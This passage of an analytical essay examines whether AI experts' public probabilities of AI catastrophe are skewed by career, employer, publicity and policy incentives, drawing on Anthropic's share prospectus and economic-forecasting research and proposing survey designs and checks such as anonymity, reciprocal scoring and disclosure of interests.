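Anthropic's share prospectus is just as hard to interpret. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and its section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But American law requires companies to disclose such risks. A company may face lawsuits if it leaves out a danger but loses little by listing too many, which could explain much of the warning. The founders also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), so the danger is also part of their pitch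 to investors.

*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy* answers the critics by pointing out that most executives of large technology companies play down the risk of extinction. The warnings come from the leaders of specialised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be odd if the whole industry gained from alarm. This is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because a company that sells only AI may gain more than others from making AI sound powerful.

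Selection may also explain why people's sincere beliefs match their interests. Banks tend to win clients whom their analysts already admire, and people who already think AI will be powerful and dangerous may be more likely to start companies to build it safely. Sam Altman's 2015 warning came before OpenAI existed. In Undark, a law professor who knows many signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk thinks most of them are genuinely concerned, but also that market forces play a role and that the industry benefits.

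Anthropic has also accepted some commercial costs. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. This is evidence that the company will sometimes put a principle before revenue, but that principle wasn't about extinction. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that business and political pressure would not set the pace of its work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). That promise is weak evidence until the company has to give something up to keep it.

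Researchers could learn more from people whose interests change. As AI company staff sell their shares, their stated probabilities should rise if they had been understating the risk to protect the shares' value, and fall if they had been overstating it to promote the company. A rise after someone resigns is weaker evidence of understatement, since people may resign because they have become more worried.

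### The wish to influence a decision

Non-voting members of the Fed's interest rate committee had a motive to slant their forecasts because they cared about the decision their voting colleagues were about to make. AI experts are in a similar position. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Scher and colleagues cite experts' stated probabilities to argue for an international halt. An expert has a reason to overstate the probability of catastrophe if they want restrictions, or to understate it if they fear them.

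The motive to sway policy is just as strong when forecasts are anonymous or there is no outcome to check them against. If a warning leads people to prevent a catastrophe, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine forecasters who exaggerate how fast extreme weather will worsen to win support for a carbon tax. To discourage this, they propose rewarding explanations only when the explanations make other forecasters more accurate.

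A survey could test for this motive by telling a random half of its respondents that lawmakers will use the results. The two halves would know the same things about AI, so any clear difference in their answers would point to strategy. The average might not change if advocates and opponents shifted their answers in opposite directions, so the organisers should ask about policy views beforehand and compare the two halves within each camp.

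### Acting on a low probability

Experts can support drastic precautions without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of disaster is above 2 percent, because half of 2 percent of $100 billion is $1 billion. An expert who believes the probability is 5 percent should support the rule, and doesn't need to claim it is 30 percent to justify that support.

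The factory economist's forecast had to include a safety margin because it was itself the production plan. A probability of catastrophe is only one input to a decision that somebody else will make, and that person can allow for the costs separately. If an expert who believes 1 percent says 5 percent to be safe, the expert and the minister both add a margin for the same danger. A minister using the 2 percent threshold will then adopt the rule, which will cost $1 billion and prevent $0.5 billion of damage on average.

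The threshold could be far lower for extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance is unacceptable, since governments impose strict safety measures against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. If they are right, advocates of a halt gain little by arguing that the chance is 30 percent instead of 10.

Experts are again tempted to raise their numbers if politicians ignore small probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Brysse and colleagues quote, described a "double ethical bind" between being effective and being honest, and hoped that scientists would manage both. A probability raised for a good cause is still strategically biased, and it misleads anyone who uses it for a different decision.

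Listeners can make the opposite mistake and treat support for a halt as proof that someone expects disaster. They may also read more into a number than the speaker meant. Axios points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but nobody would board an aircraft with those odds.

### How well each mechanism transfers

A strong rating in the table means that the conditions behind a distortion in economic forecasts also hold for AI, whether or not anyone has measured the distortion in experts' stated probabilities.

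| Mechanism | Condition in economics | Does it hold for AI catastrophe? | Direction to expect | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Employers judge people on a growing record | Jobs are at stake, but no record exists | Unclear, though people may revise old numbers too little | Weak |
| Publicity from being right alone | An audience ranks forecasters after the outcome | No | None | Weak |
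| Publicity as a standing pessimist or optimist | Journalists want opposing voices | Yes | Away from the middle, up or down | Strong |
| Employer's interest | The employer gains from one kind of forecast | The employer may gain from alarm or reassurance | Up or down | Partial |
| Wish to influence a decision | Someone will act on the forecast | Yes | Up for supporters of restrictions, down for opponents | Strong |
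| Fear of standing out | Straying from the consensus is costly | Yes, but each community has its own consensus | Towards colleagues | Partial |

### Practical checks

Survey organisers could ask experts who have stated a probability in public to answer the same question anonymously in the same month, but some would repeat their published number. Organisers could instead recruit experts willing to answer either anonymously or under their names, and randomly choose whose names to print. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, a survey with 100 people in each group would reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points or more, which is larger than the median answer in the 2023 survey. With 1,000 people in each group, it would detect a gap of 2.5 points.

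Organisers can also pay for careful answers before the outcome is known. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend, each team of skilled forecasters tries to predict another team's median forecast. In an experiment described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), forecasts scored this way were significantly more accurate than unscored forecasts, and almost as accurate as forecasts scored against the truth. But a team that knows something the other team doesn't may score better by leaving it out of its forecast, and two teams can agree on a mistaken forecast.

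**Disclosure of interests.** Experts could disclose their employer, shareholdings, grants, confidentiality agreements and policy positions alongside their probability estimates. Readers could then compare the estimates of people with different stakes without accusing anyone of bias. A difference between shareholders and others wouldn't prove bias, because people who worry less about AI may be more willing to work for the companies that build it.

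**Short-term questions.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament. On four tests of AI ability, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. But across the resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views on existential risk, so short-term records don't yet show whose probability of catastrophe to trust. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* warns that contests with prizes for the top few can also distort short-term forecasts.

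Readers can still use near-term questions to test whether an expert's probability of catastrophe follows from the stated reasons. Suppose an expert gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do most AI research by 2028, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 35 percent if it can and 5 percent if it can't. The overall risk is then 20 percent. If 2028 passes without such a system, the expert should lower the estimate to about 5 percent or give a new reason for keeping it at 20.

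**Consistency between stated odds and conduct.** Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 percent may still work on AI because they sincerely think others would build it anyway, which is how Elon Musk has explained taking part. Critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Asking how much a person's own work changes the risk is more useful than asking why they haven't quit.

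Experts' private finances don't reveal much more about their beliefs. A 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years reduces the value of saving for later by only about 2 percent a year, and a 5 percent chance reduces it by about half a percent. An expert's age, children or mortgage would easily hide the difference.
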